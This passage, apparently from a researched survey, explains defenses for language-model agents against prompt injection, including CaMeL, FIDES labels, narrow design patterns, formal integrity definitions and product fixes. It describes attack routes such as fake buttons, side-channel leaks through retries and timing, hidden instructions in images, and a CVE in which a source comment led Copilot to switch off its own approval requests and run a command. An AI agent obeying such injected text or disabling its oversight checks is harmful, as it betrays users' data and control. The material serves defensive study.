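A plan can contain branches, such as what to do if a web page shows an error. Outside text cannot add a branch to the plan, but it can affect which one the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found that a fake button could lead an agent to take a dangerous branch of its own plan. The paper calls this branch steering and tests a partial defense, in which the system checks what is on the screen in more than one way.

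*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026) proposed COBRA, a system that fixes in advance which sites each branch may contact and which values it may pass to a tool. A branch that only looks up prices could then be barred from placing an order, whatever buttons the page displayed.

A program's choices can also reveal secrets. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One arises because CaMeL updates a value's label only when the program changes the value. If a secret account balance causes the program to skip the change, the value keeps its public label, even though the fact that it hasn't changed reveals something about the balance.

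The other gap turns the policy check into an oracle. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside a loop that retries after a failure, and CaMeL does not track information through that loop. If a secret determines whether the check blocks an attempt, each attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Garby and colleagues report no fix for CaMeL. However, the plan comes from the user's request, so an outsider can't simply write the necessary lines into it. The gaps show that CaMeL's guarantee is weaker than it looks, but they don't show that stealing data this way would be easy.

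Tallam and Miller describe three more side channels: how often a loop runs, whether a program stops with an error, and how long the program takes. For example, if a program contacts a website once for every unpaid invoice, the site's owner can count the requests to learn how many invoices there are. Tallam and Miller propose blocking some tool calls in loops that depend on a secret, treating errors and successes alike, and making sensitive steps take a fixed time, like the delays that protect shared caches. They do not report that CaMeL has adopted these changes.

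### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models can offer reliable guarantees. They ask instead which useful agents could be made safe by giving up some generality. All six of their design patterns require that once a model has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful effects.

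| Pattern | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results cannot influence the model | Requests that nobody foresaw, and any response to the results |
| Plan, then execute: the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything | Outside text cannot add a tool call | Changes of plan; the text can still alter what a call contains |
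| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A hostile document affects only its own answer | Tasks that cannot be split up this way |
| Dual model: a quarantined model reads, and a privileged one acts | The model with the tools never reads outside text | Full knowledge of the content; the quarantined model's output may be false |
| Code, then execute: the model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Outside text cannot add a step to the program | Steps that nobody can plan in advance |
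| Context minimisation: the software removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Hostile text in the request cannot shape the answer | Details of the request that would have improved the answer |

The patterns protect against different attackers. Context minimisation is meant for a shop chatbot that customers may try to talk into a discount. A fixed plan does not protect against a hostile user, because the user's words determine the plan. Map-reduce suits a search for this month's invoices. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, so a hostile file can be included by mistake but cannot make the agent open other files.

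Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness by following a fixed plan, because a stranger's text should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. But a fixed plan does not protect the content of a reply. If the quarantined model drafts an answer to an attacker and also has access to private mail, the draft may contain some of that mail in characters that don't appear on the screen. The software therefore also has to track who may read the information in the draft.

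### Labels for trust and for readers

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and limits where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft applied it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which presents a system called FIDES. One label records whether data is trusted, and another lists the people allowed to read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read a budget, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read a staffing plan, the readers of a summary of both are

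{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

FIDES can then enforce two general policies. An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it, and data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy would stop the assistant from sending private mail to a stranger, however well the mail was hidden in the reply.

For an ordinary agent, the policy on trust has much the same effect as the privilege-drop rule. Once a stranger's email enters the model's input, everything the model writes afterwards is untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables that the main model can pass on but not read. Unlike CaMeL, which requires a complete program at the start, FIDES lets the main model choose one step at a time. The main model can also query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer.

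Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES stores the emails in variables, and the quarantined model checks them for a request and returns only yes or no to the main model. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading it. A stranger who sends an email can influence the main model's decision only through that one-bit answer, which is too short to carry an instruction. The stranger can still invent a meeting, so the operator has to decide whether that is acceptable.

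*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (2025) bases its design on this idea. The quarantined model can send the privileged model numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, but not free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without policies, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. No attack succeeded against either agent once policies were added. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

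| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the usefulness lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies seldom interfered and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over an ordinary agent with the same policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Completion rates under attack are less reliable because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows, some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the agent needs for the task.

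The attacks also failed partly because of how Costa and colleagues chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, and a single field wrongly marked as trusted could let an instruction in. The guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can observe the order or timing of tool calls may still learn something about the data behind them.

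### Proofs about information flow

A benchmark can't show that tracking has no gaps, so Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes it on. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that, roughly speaking, changing a secret input does not change the probabilities of the public outputs. The proof covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. It allows for the small leak when a program fails to finish, and it makes an explicit exception for a command that lets a programmer mark untrusted data as trusted, as "endorsement" did for Hardy's compiler. An auditor can look for that command, whereas Garby and colleagues argue that in FIDES one can't tell a permitted relaxation from a real leak.

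The proof covers the actual software that calls the language model, which Garby and colleagues believe is a first for an agent. With its policy checks always on, their agent completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Such a proof shows that the software enforces its labels, but somebody still has to choose the right labels and policies.

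### When is it wrong to follow an invoice?

Traditional definitions of integrity require that untrusted data not influence trusted actions. A useful agent breaks this rule whenever it pays the amount on an invoice. Dongol proposes comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan and reads the same kind of outside text but never obeys instructions in it. The real agent has "relative integrity" if an attacker can make it do only what some document could have made the reference agent do.

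Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains the instruction "change the payee to Mallory" and the agent follows it, the result satisfies the definition, because the attacker could have written Mallory's name in the payee field. If the agent also follows an instruction in the invoice to send Mallory another £1,000, or to delete the email afterwards, the result violates the definition, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice or delete anything.

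To state this formally, write TE(τ) for the sequence of trusted inputs and effects in a run τ of the agent. In the strictest version, every run τ of the real agent needs a run τ̂ of the reference agent, from a matching start, with

TE(τ̂) = TE(τ).

The ordinary version requires this only when runs with the same trusted inputs have different outcomes. If an agent pays the wrong person no matter what the invoice contains, it has a bug, but an attacker cannot exploit that bug through the invoice.

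Gallo's "authority to cause" needs a list of what each requester may cause. The definition offers one answer to this problem by allowing a sender to cause whatever an agent that ignores instructions would have done with some document the sender could write. This still allows ordinary fraud, because a false invoice can make both agents pay Mallory. The operator therefore needs another safeguard, such as a list of approved payees.

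Integrity alone does not protect secrets. EchoLeak passes Dongol's test of integrity, since Copilot could include images in its answers anyway, but fails the matching test of confidentiality. Even passing both tests is not always enough. In the online game Tensor Trust, players protect an account with a prompt that contains a secret code, and a model decides who gets in. One 18-character input opened 43 accounts, which had 36 different codes between them. Dongol placed an invented private record behind each of these accounts and replayed the model's recorded answers.

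The integrity test passed because a person with the right code would get the same reply, and the confidentiality test passed too. But no single honest input could have opened all the accounts. Dongol's stronger property, "relative robustness", therefore requires the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both the leak and the effects. Using ordinary software to compare the code fixed the flaw in the replay, much as a working comparison of email addresses would have protected Meta's users. The 43 accounts were selected as examples, so they do not show how common the weakness was.

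### Labels that survive a handover

Labels protect a chain of agents only if a compromised agent can't remove or swap them. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the software that connects agents to tools in charge of the labels. When a tool extracts concealed text, for example from an image, this software signs a label marking the text as untrusted. It also keeps its own record of what has entered each agent's input and checks that record before a sensitive call, so an agent gains nothing by presenting a valid label from harmless data.

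The researchers tested 24 hostile messages hidden in images by three methods. All 24 caused a leak in the undefended system, 62.5% did with either of two text scanners in place, and none did with the signed labels. Unsigned labels worked equally well inside one system but failed when a compromised agent passed them on. Signing works only if the key stays inside the connecting software, and it failed in the four-agent experiment, where the attacker held the key.

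### Who writes the policies?

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds it hard to work out permissions, so he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to do it. Tallam and Miller expect large companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. They recommend a central policy language with shared rules. This would reduce the repetition, but, as with ScopeGate, somebody still has to decide what each agent may do.

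General policies can help. For example, a rule that data may go only to people who can already read it doesn't require a separate list for every task. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to determine who could read it, though they note that someone may have shared the email more widely.

Such rules cannot settle every case. The same instruction to delete a file may be part of a cleanup the user requested or an attempt to destroy data. Siu and colleagues therefore argue that a check must also consider whether the user authorized the objective and whether the action serves it. They define these conditions precisely, but a program that tests them has to infer which text led to an action from a neural network's behavior, and nobody has a perfect method for that. Another language model could make the judgment, but an attacker might mislead that model too.

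### Do people read what they approve?

Many designs send doubtful cases to the user, who may approve them by habit if there are many. Willison points out that this can happen to experts. In March 2025, the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while tired from jet lag.

In Dongol's model, approving one exact call, with its arguments, protects the user. Approving the agent's next use of a tool doesn't reliably protect them, because a hostile instruction can use up the permission. The proof assumes that users approve only what they want, which a tired person may not do. Even a careful reader can't see data hidden in invisible characters, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that reviewing a message by voice is harder than reviewing it on a screen.

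To reduce the number of questions, Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. An assistant could list calendar events without asking, request a quick confirmation before moving a file on the basis of untrusted data, and require stronger proof of approval for a bank transfer. This seems sensible, but they did not test it on agents, and the evidence they cite comes from other kinds of access control.

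### Tasks that strict labels block

Strict labels suit some jobs much better than others. Costa and colleagues found that the agent had to see a result before it could choose its next step in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Many banking tasks failed because the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy was meant to prevent. A stronger model can use variables more skilfully, but the policy would still block those actions.

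Operators can recover some of these tasks by giving the software more trusted information. In Dongol's model of a banking agent, a fence blocked payment of a legitimate bill. A list of the user's known billers let the payment through and still stopped payments to strangers, though it would not prevent a hostile instruction from making the agent pay a known biller twice. Yocam and colleagues added a procedure for marking particular data as trusted, with an audit record. This raised the share of legitimate tasks their system completed from 67% to 100%. No attack succeeded in that test either, but the safety of each exception depends on whether it was right to grant it.

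### Changes in products

Microsoft has made narrower changes of this kind. A flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-53773 let a comment in a source file make GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, turn off its own approval requests and then run a command. Since version 1.104 of the editor VS Code, automatic approval of commands has been off unless the user turns it on, and the agent must ask before it edits the project's settings files. Dongol proved in a simplified model that keeping the settings out of the agent's reach and requiring approval for every command prevents this attack.

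After EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot reportedly began removing embedded images and one type of link from outside email. Both changes block particular attack routes. They interfere less with ordinary work than tracking data through the whole assistant would, but a new route would need another fix.
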